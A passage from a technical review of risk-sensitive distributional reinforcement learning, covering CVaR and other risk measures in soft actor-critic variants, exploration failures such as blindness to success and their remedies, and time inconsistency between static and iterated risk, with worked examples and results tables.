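B falls 38 short of its mean 5% of the time, so the square root is √(0.05 × 38²), or about 8.5. With β = 1, B scores about 1.5.

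The table adds action C from the discussion of Gaussian DSAC, which returns 8 but has a 5% chance of 48.

| Risk measure | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR(0.25) | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| CVaR(0.1) | 10 | −8 | 8 |
| Wang(0.75) | 10 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| MSD(1) | 10 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| CPW(0.71) | 10 | 7.7 | 13.5 |

A Gaussian critic cannot distinguish B from C, but with accurate quantiles, every measure here except the mean ranks C above B. CPW also ranks C above the certain return of 10, so it is not a cautious measure. Ma and colleagues call it a hybrid. It slightly favours risk when returns are symmetric around their mean.

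CVaR(β) is also the lowest average that an opponent could force by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/β, while keeping the total probability at 1. With β = 0.1, the opponent can raise the chance of B's loss from 5% to 50%, and the average drops to −8. This interpretation matters for robots trained in simulation. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, give this robustness to modelling errors as one reason to use risk measures in navigation. CVaR does not protect against a loss to which the critic gives zero probability, because multiplying zero leaves it at zero.

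An algorithm can compute a distortion measure from a quantile critic in two ways. If the inverse of g has a simple formula, the algorithm can evaluate the critic at different quantile fractions. For CVaR(0.1), it multiplies every fraction by 0.1 and averages the resulting quantiles. Ten evenly spaced fractions then all fall in the worst tenth, and for action B, five of the quantiles are −28 and five are 12. Otherwise, the algorithm can keep its usual fractions and multiply each quantile by g′(τ), as Ma and colleagues do for CPW. For CVaR(0.1), this would use only two of twenty evenly spaced quantiles. Evaluating extra quantiles in the tail makes the calculation finer but adds no information about rare events.

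### RDSAC: caution about rewards but not about entropy

Ma and colleagues call the risk-sensitive form of their algorithm RDSAC. It can't apply a risk measure directly to the soft return, because the soft return includes the entropy bonus. The bonus is larger for unlikely actions, so the soft return varies even when every reward is fixed. A risk-averse measure would penalise this variation and so discourage the randomness that the bonus is meant to encourage.

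RDSAC therefore splits the soft return into a reward part, Z_R, and an entropy part, Z_H:

Z = Z_R + α Z_H

Z_R adds up discounted rewards, and Z_H adds up the discounted values of −log π from the next step on. Each part has its own distributional Bellman equation, and the critic learns the quantiles of both. The two critic networks share all their weights except those of the last layer. The actor then minimises

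α log π(a|s) − α E[Z_H(s,a)] − ρ[Z_R(s,a)]

The first two terms reward present and future randomness exactly as in SAC, and only the last term depends on the risk measure. The actor uses only the mean of Z_H, so the critic does not have to learn how the two parts vary together.

The critic evaluates the actor's current policy, so the risk measure affects the critic's targets only by changing that policy. As the policy becomes more cautious, the critic's quantiles change. At each state, the actor improves the risk measure of the return from that state on, which is not always the same as reducing the risk of the whole episode.

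### Two tests with a danger zone

Standard MuJoCo tasks are a poor test of caution because they are deterministic, so Ma and colleagues used two navigation tasks with random penalties. They trained five seeds for each risk measure and tested each policy over 100 episodes.

In Risky Mass Point, a point has to reach a corner of a square with a circular danger zone in the middle. The chance of a penalty of 10 is 10% at the centre of the zone and falls to about 0.2% at its edge. The reward is also higher when the point gets closer to the goal and finishes quickly, so a detour lowers it. The table shows the results after 200,000 training steps.

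| Trained on | Average | Mean of worst quarter | Mean of worst tenth | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −7.20 | −10.53 | −13.61 | −19.25 |
| CVaR(0.25) | −7.13 | −9.59 | −11.04 | −16.34 |
| CVaR(0.1) | −7.35 | −9.76 | −10.80 | −14.17 |
| Wang(0.75) | −7.12 | −9.67 | −11.28 | −16.95 |
| CPW(0.71) | −7.16 | −10.21 | −12.89 | −19.11 |
| MSD(1) | −7.20 | −9.66 | −11.01 | −15.33 |

Training on CVaR(0.1) raises the mean of the worst tenth of returns from −13.6 to −10.8 and lowers the average return by only 0.15, about as much as the neutral agent's average varies between seeds. Each CVaR agent has the best score on the measure it trained on. An ordinary critic could not have found this improvement, because it estimates only the average return, which is nearly the same for all six agents.

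Risky Ant replaces the point with a four-legged robot that has to learn to walk as well as navigate. The playground is ten units wide, the danger zone has a radius of three, and the penalty is 200. Training lasted 3 million steps.

| Trained on | Average | Mean of worst quarter | Mean of worst tenth | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −442 | −671 | −813 | −1,409 |
| CVaR(0.25) | −427 | −646 | −776 | −1,123 |
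| CVaR(0.1) | −920 | −1,371 | −1,623 | −2,088 |
| Wang(0.75) | −384 | −554 | −651 | −947 |
| CPW(0.71) | −423 | −644 | −779 | −1,245 |
| MSD(1) | −397 | −591 | −718 | −1,276 |

Here, training on CVaR(0.1) does worse than training on the mean in every column, including the worst tenth, which it is meant to improve. Its results vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 673 for the worst tenth. Wang(0.75) does best in every column. Ma and colleagues explain that CVaR(0.1) hinders exploration by giving too little weight to large rewards, and that the agent failed to master the task in the time available. They recommend Wang and MSD for complex control.

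These scores reflect how well each agent learned as much as how cautious it became. Every agent except CVaR(0.1) had a better average than the agent trained to maximise the average, so the neutral agent cannot have found the best policy for its own objective. One possible reason is reward clipping, which limits rewards to between −10 and 10. If Ma and colleagues also used it in Risky Ant, the agents trained with a penalty of 10 but were tested with a penalty of 200. At the centre of the zone, the expected penalty would have been about 1 in training and 20 in the test. A neutral agent would then cross the zone too often, and a mildly cautious one would happen to correct part of this error. In Risky Mass Point the penalty was already 10, so clipping changed little, and the agents' averages hardly differ.

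### Why strong caution can stop an agent from learning

A lack of exploration could explain why CVaR(0.1) failed, whereas clipping does not. Suppose, for example, that a robot is learning to walk to a target and scores −300 when it arrives and −900 when it fails. The table shows a policy's value under each measure as its success rate improves.

| Success rate | Mean | Wang(0.75) | MSD(1) | CVaR(0.25) | CVaR(0.1) |
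|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −900 | −900 | −900 | −900 | −900 |
| 50% | −600 | −764 | −812 | −900 | −900 |
| 75% | −450 | −618 | −675 | −900 | −900 |
| 90% | −360 | −479 | −531 | −540 | −900 |

Under CVaR(0.1), a policy that succeeds nine times out of ten scores no better than one that always fails, so the actor gets no signal to improve until its success rate exceeds 90%. Under Wang and MSD, the score rises with the success rate from the start. Real failures vary in severity, so some signal usually remains under CVaR(0.1). Even so, the cautious measures rank in the same order in the last row as they do in the Risky Ant results.

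Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem blindness to success. They studied policy gradient methods, which run a batch of episodes and raise the probability of the actions that led to higher returns. The usual version for CVaR(β) learns only from the worst share β of each batch. If more than that share of episodes end with the same lowest return, the selected episodes are all equally bad and the gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

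n · exp(−2N(w − β)²)

where N is the number of episodes in a batch and w is the share of episodes tied at the lowest return. With 400 episodes per batch, β = 0.05 and a quarter of episodes tied, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

In the Guarded Maze, an agent that maximizes its average return takes the riskier route. It loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short route passes a guard post. In 20% of episodes a guard is there and takes an average of 32 points, so the expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points. The extra steps on the long route lose the agent more than that, so the short route has the better average, but the long route is much better in the worst 5% of episodes.

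| Algorithm | Average | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, trained on the mean | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN, trained on the mean | 3 | −73 |
| Policy gradient, trained on CVaR(0.05) | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, trained on the mean but acting on CVaR(0.05) | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, trained on CVaR(0.05) | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, their remedy | 2 | −7 |

The agent trained with a CVaR policy gradient learned to avoid the guard by never reaching the target, so it always lost 32 points. During training, it took the long route in up to half of its episodes, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%, so it never learned from them.

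A distributional critic did not solve the problem. QR-DQN, the quantile algorithm of Dabney and colleagues, also scored −32 in every test episode when it trained on CVaR. Training on the mean and switching to CVaR only at the end did even worse, because the critic had learned the returns of a policy that the agent no longer followed. The risk measure therefore has to be part of training, where it can cause blindness to success. QR-DQN lacks the entropy bonus that might help RDSAC find the long route by chance. But a varied policy did not help the policy gradient agent, which often found that route without learning from it.

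### Ways to restore exploration

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, separates bad luck from bad decisions. An episode can end badly because a guard was present or because the agent wandered about, and only the first is a reason for caution. CeSoR starts with the mean as its objective and gradually lowers β to its target level over the first 80% of training. It also samples harder conditions, such as more frequent guards and higher payments, and uses weights to correct for this sampling. This exposes the agent to successful strategies while evaluating them under bad conditions.

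Both parts were necessary. With the gradual schedule alone, the agent settled on the short route while its objective was still close to the mean. By the time β was low enough to rule that route out, the agent had stopped trying the long one. With the harder conditions alone, it still failed to learn from successful episodes. CeSoR also reduced the penalty in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% in a driving game, where the agent has to follow an erratic car without hitting it. There, the standard CVaR method did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR.

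CeSoR needs a simulator, or some other way to control the training conditions, and a designer who knows which conditions to vary. It also works only with policy gradient methods, so adding it to DSAC would require changes.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that caution is often necessary in only a few states. A driver on an empty highway can drive normally. Their policy mixes a neutral policy, πₙ, with an adjustable one, π′:

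π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πₙ(a|s)

The neutral part learns from all stored episodes, while the CVaR gradient trains the adjustable part and the weight w(s). In a version of the maze, the weight on the adjustable part was high only near the start, where the two routes divide. Luo and colleagues also modified some MuJoCo tasks to include clear risks. They report that in some of these tasks their method learned cautious policies, while the standard CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable one.

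A simpler remedy is to keep every episode but limit how much a good one can count. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) cap each episode's return R at C and maximise the average of min(R, C). They prove that any policy that maximises this average also maximises CVaR(β) if C equals the β-quantile of returns under the policy with the best CVaR(β). With a cap of 10, action A still averages 10, while B drops to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 28 = 8.1. In the walking example, a cap of −300 changes nothing, so every additional success counts in full.

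Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm moves it gradually towards the β-quantile of recent returns and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. Mead and colleagues tested this on a harder Guarded Maze, in which the agent loses points until it reaches the target. The algorithm learned the long route in all six runs. A CVaR version of the policy gradient algorithm PPO learned it in two of six runs, took the short route in one and never reached the target in three.

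The minimum cap has to be tuned carefully, however. In the mazes, the value the theory recommends led the agent to the short route, but a much lower value worked. In Lunar Lander, where one landing side offered a higher but very variable reward, a low minimum did not work reliably, so the researchers had to train a neutral agent for 400,000 steps first to find a suitable value. Luo and colleagues' mixture also did badly on this task and converged to the neutral policy, probably because the neutral and cautious policies land on opposite sides.

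*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) changes which actions the agent tries, whereas the three remedies above change how it learns from the episodes it has. The method adds optimism to the learned return distribution so that the agent searches systematically for a good CVaR policy instead of relying on random actions.

### Training many levels of caution together

Choi and colleagues developed risk-conditioned DSAC so that a user can change a robot's level of caution while it is running, but the method may also help with exploration. The right level can depend on the place, since a robot that keeps well away from pedestrians may be unable to pass through a narrow corridor. RDSAC would need a separate training run for each level, whereas risk-conditioned DSAC gives the level to both the actor and the critic as an input. The critic needs it because the returns that follow an action depend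 on how cautiously the robot behaves afterwards.

During training, the algorithm draws a random risk level for each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. When it later learns from a stored transition, it can use that episode's level ("stored") or draw a new one ("resampled"). Resampling is possible because a one-step target doesn't depend on which policy collected the data. A cautious policy can therefore learn from states that only a bolder policy would have visited.

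Choi and colleagues trained one agent on CVaR(β), with β between 0 and 1, and another on a power-law measure:

g(τ) = 1 − (1 − τ)^k

with k between 1 and 3. For whole numbers, this is the average of the lowest of k independent returns, so k = 1 is the mean. Unlike RDSAC, both agents apply the measure to the soft return, and so treat variation in the entropy bonus as risk.

The task was to drive a wheeled robot through a series of waypoints among moving obstacles. The robot lost 10 points for a collision and earned 10 for reaching the goal. Its sensors could not detect everything around it, so outcomes were uncertain even where the simulator was not random. The "narrow" sensors covered less than a quarter of the full circle, and the "sparse" ones measured distances in only 18 directions. After 5,000 training episodes, Choi and colleagues tested each agent for 500 episodes in 50 new environments.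 The table gives the average number of collisions per episode, with the average reward in brackets.

| Agent | Narrow sensors | Sparse sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-conditioned, CVaR(0.25) | 0.67 (404) | 0.19 (488) |
| Risk-conditioned, CVaR(0.5) | 0.59 (451) | 0.29 (512) |
| Risk-conditioned, CVaR(0.75) | 0.81 (452) | 0.42 (508) |
| Risk-conditioned, CVaR(1), the mean | 1.15 (459) | 0.55 (505) |
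| Risk-conditioned, power law, k = 1.5 | 0.68 (507) | 0.23 (488) |
| Risk-conditioned, power law, k = 2 | 0.58 (515) | 0.21 (482) |
| Risk-conditioned, power law, k = 2.5 | 0.48 (512) | 0.17 (479) |
| Risk-conditioned, power law, k = 3 | 0.50 (509) | 0.21 (473) |
| Quantile DSAC, CVaR(0.25) | 1.05 (432) | 0.76 (417) |
| Quantile DSAC, CVaR(0.75) | 0.72 (300) | 0.63 (515) |
| Quantile DSAC, power law, k = 2 | 0.73 (499) | 0.80 (513) |
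| Quantile DSAC, power law, k = 3 | 1.14 (469) | 0.54 (526) |
| SAC with double collision penalty | 1.58 (488) | 0.81 (506) |
| SAC | 1.76 (477) | 1.62 (492) |

The risk-conditioned rows use resampling. Averaged over the four settings that all versions share, the resampling version had 0.64 collisions with narrow sensors, compared with 0.95 for the stored version and 0.91 for separately trained DSAC agents. With sparse sensors, the averages were 0.26, 0.44 and 0.68, respectively.

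The input works broadly as intended, since lowering β mostly reduces collisions. But caution accounts for only part of the advantage over SAC. At CVaR(1), the risk-conditioned agent maximises the mean, yet it still has a third fewer collisions than SAC with narrow sensors and two thirds fewer with sparse ones. Doubling the collision penalty had much less effect with narrow sensors, although it halved SAC's collisions with sparse ones. (The agent in that row also trained on a range of penalties, with the penalty's size as an input.)

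The results for the separately trained agents are consistent with the exploration problem. DSAC trained only on CVaR(0.25) had more collisions than DSAC trained only on CVaR(0.75), with either kind of sensor. The risk-conditioned agent did not show this pattern with sparse sensors, and at CVaR(0.25) it had far fewer collisions than the DSAC agent trained only for that level. Data from bolder episodes could explain this, but Choi and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also appear to have trained each agent only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

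Finally, the researchers tested the simulation-trained agents on a real robot with four depth cameras, sending it along a 53.7-metre office course once in each direction.

| Agent | Collisions (out, back) | Time in seconds (out, back) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-conditioned, CVaR(0.25) | 0, 0 | 107, 114 |
| Risk-conditioned, CVaR(0.75) | 0, 1 | 112, 109 |
| Risk-conditioned, power law, k = 3 | 0, 0 | 110, 116 |
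| Risk-conditioned, power law, k = 2 | 0, 1 | 107, 107 |
| Quantile DSAC, CVaR(0.25) | 0, 0 | 141, 128 |
| Quantile DSAC, CVaR(0.75) | 0, 0 | 104, 114 |
| Quantile DSAC, power law, k = 3 | 0, 0 | 109, 104 |
| Quantile DSAC, power law, k = 2 | 0, 0 | 111, 104 |
| SAC | 3, 2 | 115, 111 |

SAC collided five times in two runs. The eight risk-conditioned runs had two collisions, which Choi and colleagues describe as minor, and the eight DSAC runs had none. The cautious agents were about as fast as SAC, except for DSAC trained on CVaR(0.25), which took up to 141 seconds, compared with at most 114 for the risk-conditioned agent at the same level. Two runs per agent are too few to rank the cautious agents against one another, especially since the order was different in simulation, where separately trained DSAC had more collisions than the risk-conditioned version.

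## Does avoiding risk at each step minimise risk over a whole episode?

RDSAC's actor applies its risk measure separately in each state, to the return from that state onward. A user who asks for CVaR(0.1) more likely wants to improve the worst tenth of whole episodes. These two goals lead to the same policy when the risk measure is the mean, but with CVaR they can require different actions, even if the critic estimates every distribution perfectly.

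### A coin toss with two answers

Suppose an agent has an equal chance of reaching a good state, worth 10, or a bad state, where it can choose a guaranteed 4 or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10. There is no discounting, and the risk measure is CVaR(0.5), the mean of the worst half of outcomes.

In the bad state, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the sure 4 has the higher worst-half average. Over the whole episode, gambling has the higher worst-half average. An agent that always takes the sure 4 ends with 10 or 4, equally often, so its worst half averages 4. An agent that always gambles ends with 0 a quarter of the time and with 10 otherwise, so its worst half contains equal shares of 0 and 10, which average 5.

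The answers differ because the episodes that reach the bad state already make up the worst half. CVaR(0.5) measured from the start weights all of them equally, so the agent should maximise its average return in the bad state. Applying CVaR(0.5) again in that state counts only the worst half of these episodes, a quarter of the total.

Gambling is therefore the best plan before the toss, but the same risk measure rejects it after an unlucky toss, even though the plan already allowed for bad luck. This is time inconsistency. There are two standard ways to define risk over time. Static risk applies the measure once, to the return of the whole episode. Iterated risk, which other authors call nested or dynamic risk, applies it at every step to the value that the same rule gives the next state:

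D(s,a) = ρ[ r + γ D(s′,a′) ]

Iterated CVaR(0.5) gives the cautious plan a value of 4. It gives the gambling plan 0, because the gamble is worth 0 in the bad state and the worst half of "10 or 0" is 0.

The ordinary Bellman equation works because the average return over all episodes equals the average of the next states' average returns. CVaR lacks this property. Under the gambling plan, the two next states have CVaR(0.5) values of 10 and 0. Replacing the gamble with a certain 0 leaves both values unchanged, but the CVaR(0.5) of the episode drops from 5 to 0, so no formula that uses only the next states' CVaRs can be right in both cases.

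### What a DSAC actor optimises

For each state drawn from the replay buffer, the actor in Ma and colleagues' method maximises the risk measure of the remaining return, plus the entropy terms. The risk measure covers chance events and the agent's own random actions from the next step on, but the actor takes a plain average over the random choice of the current action.

This differs from static risk because the actor treats every state as if the episode began there, and from iterated risk because the critic passes back whole distributions instead of their CVaRs. A slightly larger game shows how the three differ. Before any toss, the agent now chooses between game 1, the game above, and game 2, where a first coin either pays 9 or leads to a second coin that pays 9 or 0. The agent makes no further choices in game 2.

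| Objective, with CVaR(0.5) | Game 1, then the sure 4 | Game 1, then the gamble | Game 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static risk | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | Game 1, then the gamble |
| Iterated risk | 4 | 0 | 0 | Game 1, then the sure 4 |
| Risk of the remaining return, state by state | 4 | ruled out in the bad state | 4.5 | Game 2 |

A DSAC-style actor takes the sure 4 in the bad state, so its critic gives game 1 a CVaR(0.5) of 4, and the actor picks game 2. Yet gambling in game 1 offers the same chances as game 2, with prizes of 10 instead of 9. The agent settles for the smaller prizes because, in the bad state of game 1, it would take the sure 4 instead of gambling.

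Lim and Malik (2022) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this problem affects the usual way of using CVaR in distributional reinforcement learning, which is to take the action with the highest CVaR in each state. In one of their two examples, which has the same structure as the coin toss, this rule misses the best static policy, even though that policy depends only on the current state. In the other, it misses the best iterated policy. Their proof concerns algorithms that choose from a list of actions, but RDSAC's actor is also trained to increase CVaR in each state, so the objection applies to it too.

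They also measured the effect in a task with three decisions, where one action gives an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other gives an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Gains and losses partly cancel over three steps, so the riskier action is best throughout for any CVaR level above about 0.63. At the last decision, the state-by-state rule ignores the rewards already collected and takes the safer action at any level below about 0.83, so it chooses wrongly between those two levels.

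### A popular shortcut that fails

One way to restore a Bellman equation is to let the level of caution change from state to state. In the coin example, CVaR(0.5) at the start should become CVaR(1), the mean, in the bad state. For a fixed policy there is an exact formula:

CVaR(β) of the episode = min over ζ of Σ ζₛ · CVaR(βζₛ/pₛ) of the return from s

Here pₛ is the true probability of next state s, and ζₛ is the probability that an imaginary opponent gives it, at most pₛ/β. In 2015, Chow and colleagues used this formula to search for policies by taking the best action for each combination of state and level. Many later papers adopted the method, partly because the level lies between 0 and 1 and so is easy to divide into a grid.

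Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the search can fail however fine the grid is. In their counterexample, two states are equally likely and the measure is CVaR(0.5), the average of the worst half of outcomes. The second state pays 10. In the first, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. With the sure 0, the worst half averages 0. With the gamble, the worst half is made up of the 20% of episodes that lose 50 and another 30% that pay 10, so it averages −14. The best achievable value is 0, but the method gives 4.

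The method gets the order of moves wrong. CVaR assumes that the agent fixes a policy and the opponent then chooses the worst probabilities for it. The method lets the agent choose its action after the opponent has committed to ζ, and an agent that moves second can do better. The opponent's best choice gives the first state a probability of 0.6, and the two actions in that state then have equal value. The method can therefore choose the gamble, which has a true value of −14, while outputting a value of 4.

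A small test could easily miss this, since the same method gives the correct value of 5 for the coin toss. Hau and colleagues list several published algorithms whose optimality claims their result refutes, and note that it also affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) confirmed the failure. The formula remains valid for evaluating a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar method does find the best policy for value at risk, the β-quantile, but that measure ignores how bad the outcomes below the quantile are.

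### Adding a running total to the state

A sound method had existed since 2011, when Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, built on another formula for CVaR:

CVaR(β) = max over b of { b − E[(b − Z)₊]/β }

The term (b − Z)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return Z falls below a threshold b, or zero if it doesn't. Once b is fixed, the agent only has to minimise an expected shortfall, and expectations do pass through a Bellman equation. The agent also needs to know how much of the threshold remains, so the method adds this number to the state and updates it after each reward:

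b′ = (b − r)/γ

In the coin example with b = 10, the gambling plan falls short by 10 in a quarter of episodes, so its expected shortfall is 2.5 and its score is 10 − 2.5/0.5 = 5. The cautious plan falls short by 6 in half of episodes, so its expected shortfall is 3 and its score is 10 − 3/0.5 = 4. These scores are the static values. The agent now also prefers the gamble once it is in the bad state, where the expected shortfall is 5 for the gamble and 6 for the sure 4.

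The best action depends on the remaining threshold, b. In the bad state, the gamble has the lower expected shortfall only if b is above 8. If the agent had already earned 6, only 4 of the original 10 would remain, and the sure 4 would cover it exactly. Past rewards can therefore change the best action in a given state, but only by changing b. An agent with an unreachable threshold maximises its average return, because every outcome falls short. An agent that can just reach its threshold is cautious, and one that is already well past it can lose some reward without falling short.

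For a fixed threshold b, minimising the expected shortfall of the return Z below b is the same as maximising the average of min(Z, b), the objective in Mead and colleagues' return capping. Return capping and the CVaR policy gradients aim at static risk, since they rank whole episodes. But Muni, Taboga and colleagues point out in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) that most such methods search only among policies that depend on the current state alone, which may exclude the best policy.

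### What the running total costs

The threshold b is continuous, and the agent has to learn good behaviour for many values of it and find the best starting value. Lim and Malik describe a procedure that alternates between finding the best policy for the current b and resetting b to the β-quantile of that policy's returns. In the coin example, the procedure can stop at the wrong answer. Starting from b = 4, the best policy takes the sure 4, and the 0.5-quantile of its returns is again 4, so the agent never discovers the gamble. Searching over all starting thresholds avoids this.

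The learning signal is also a problem. Bäuerle and Ott's version gives no reward until the end, when the agent is penalised for its shortfall. If the task has no end, a critic that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. Muni and colleagues prove that zero is the only bounded solution, so repeated updates move any bounded estimate towards zero. The true values are unbounded, because the shortfall grows without limit as the threshold rises.

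Their remedy pays the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall:

r̃ = b₊ − (b − r)₊

If the remaining threshold is 10, a reward of 4 counts as 4 and a reward of 15 counts as 10. The total differs from the old objective only by a constant that depends on the starting threshold, so the best policy is the same. However, the agent now gets feedback at every step, and the update is a γ-contraction on all bounded functions.

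Dividing by γ at every step also makes the threshold grow quickly. With γ = 0.99, it becomes about 23,000 times as large after 1,000 steps without reward. Muni and colleagues prove that capping the threshold at r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward, doesn't change the solution. They then learn values on a grid of thresholds, which gives the best policy for every CVaR level in one run. Their guarantees cover such grids but not neural actor-critic methods.

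Lim and Malik propose a compromise for neural networks that takes less computation. Their agent tracks the threshold and uses it to choose actions, but the critic learns one return distribution for each state and action, whatever the threshold. This is exact only if the best policy depends on the current state alone, and it is not known whether the learning converges. In tests on stock options, the method got better CVaRs than the state-by-state rule, especially at low CVaR levels. On the Atari game *Asterix*, with three seeds and a target of CVaR(0.25), the state-by-state agents did worse than risk-neutral ones even on that measure, while the proposed method did better overall.

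In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) extend the running total, which they call stock, to many other goals, such as keeping a return near a target or trading average return against constraint violations. They learn a full return distribution for each combination of state and stock. They note that without stock, distributional dynamic programming can only solve problems that ordinary dynamic programming can also solve. Learning the distribution is therefore not enough to optimise static CVaR, because the agent also needs to know what it has already earned. Their agent adds stock to QR-DQN, and in the Atari game *Pong* a single trained agent could reach various final scores on request.

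*Beyond CVaR* (2025) covers static spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles in which a better outcome never gets more weight than a worse one. CVaR and the Wang measure with a positive β are both examples. The paper also uses the learned distributions to work out which risk measure the best policy in effect applies at each later stage. In the coin example, the policy in effect applies the mean in the bad state.

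None of the DSAC versions described so far tracks a running total. Adding one should be feasible, because risk-conditioned DSAC already gives its networks a risk level as an extra input and could add a threshold in the same way. The environment's response doesn't depend on the threshold b, so the algorithm could reuse each stored transition with many values of b. This would ease Lim and Malik's concern that an agent might have to experience the same transition many times.

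### Why entropic risk is different

Entropic risk avoids the conflict without any extra state. With a risk aversion of λ > 0, it is

ρ[Z] = −(1/λ) log E[ exp(−λZ) ]

For small λ, this is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. It can be computed recursively with a Bellman equation because the exponential of a sum is a product. Without discounting, exp(−λ(r + Z′)) equals exp(−λr) · exp(−λZ′), so past rewards contribute the same factor for every available action and cannot change the actions' ranking.

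| Risk aversion | Bad state: sure 4 | Bad state: gamble | Episode: sure 4 | Episode: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.05 | 4 | 4.38 | 6.78 | 6.99 |
| λ = 0.1 | 4 | 3.80 | 6.56 | 6.43 |

A mildly cautious agent gambles and a more cautious one takes the sure 4, but each makes the same choice before and after the toss. Static and state-by-state risk would therefore not conflict for an undiscounted RDSAC agent with this measure, apart from the effect of its entropy bonus. Ma and colleagues used other measures in their experiments.

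With discounting, the result is no longer exact. Because λγZ′ replaces λZ′, keeping the same objective requires a risk aversion of λγ at the next step, λγ² at the one after, and so on. With γ = 0.99, risk aversion falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 steps, so the best policy depends on the time as well as the state. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) keeps λ constant by using an approximation that holds when γ is close to 1. Its algorithm changes SAC only slightly, uses discrete actions, and is designed to be robust to changes in the environment.

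They prefer entropic risk to CVaR partly because the agent learns from all the data instead of only the tail. Its drawback is that the meaning of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, λ = 0.1 describes a much more cautious agent, while CVaR's "worst tenth of episodes" means the same thing as before. The exponential also makes rare losses dominate the score quickly as λ grows. Action B, which returns 12 but has a 5% chance of −28, scores 9.6 at λ = 0.01 and −1.0 at λ = 0.1.

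*Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2024) treats entropic risk and CVaR as members of one family. Each is the largest value of b + E[u(Z − b)] over all b, where Z is the return and u differs between the two. For CVaR, u has a kink at zero, so past rewards can change the ranking of actions by shifting the return relative to the kink. For entropic risk, u is exponential, so past rewards only rescale the comparison between actions and leave their ranking unchanged.

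### The case for iterated risk

Iterated risk satisfies a Bellman equation by construction. Ruszczyński set out the theory in 2010 in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*. For iterated CVaR, the Bellman update is a γ-contraction, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no memory of past rewards. It also has no reason to change its plan partway through an episode.

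Avoiding risk at each step also keeps an agent cautious after bad luck. An agent that maximises static CVaR(0.5) is indifferent to risk in the bad state, where a loss might do the most harm. Static CVaR can also permit waste after good luck. In one of Bäuerle and Ott's examples, two policies tie with a CVaR of 0.4 in costs, although one incurs an unnecessary cost of 0.2 in the lucky half of cases. Static risk also depends on which moment counts as the start, and a robot in continuous operation has no natural starting point.

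Bäuerle and Ott partly defend the static objective. A decision maker can express caution by fixing the threshold b instead of the share β. The agent then minimises the expected shortfall below b, and its plan remains optimal as it updates the remaining threshold. The inconsistency arises only if the agent resets the threshold partway through by reapplying CVaR(β).

The main objection to iterated risk is that "it compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step" (*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2023). Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin twenty times and earns 1 for each head. The average return in the worst half of episodes is 8.2. Iterated CVaR(0.5) is 0, a return that occurs less than once in a million episodes.

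Lim and Malik show that iterated CVaR can also be too optimistic. Suppose an agent earns 10 if it survives two steps, each with a 25% chance of failure, and nothing otherwise. It fails in about 44% of episodes, so successes make up only an eighth of the worst half, and the static CVaR(0.5) is 1.25. Iterated CVaR(0.5) doubles the chance of failure at each step to 50%, which leaves a 25% chance of success and a value of 2.5. The β in iterated CVaR therefore does not correspond to any fixed share of episodes, which makes it hard to explain to a user. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) likewise describes static measures as often more intuitive.

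Quantile DSAC could learn iterated CVaR with a small change to the critic. Each target would back up only the CVaR of the next state's quantiles, instead of all the quantiles. The critic would then learn how that number varies over one step, and the CVaR of the distribution it learns would be the iterated value.

### When the difference matters

The objectives conflict only when an agent must still choose between safety and average return after chance has decided part of the outcome. If the sure payment in the coin example were 6 instead of 4, it would be the better choice under every objective. If a crash ends the episode, no later decisions remain on which the objectives could conflict, though they can still differ on how much risk to take beforehand. Conflict is more likely in tasks where many small, independent gains and losses add up, as in Lim and Malik's three-step task.

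Discounting gives the state-by-state rule an advantage in long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts for only 0.7% of its size in the discounted return from the first step, so an agent optimising static CVaR of that return would gain little by preventing it. A DSAC actor also trains on the states just before the crash, and the crash counts almost in full in the return from those states.

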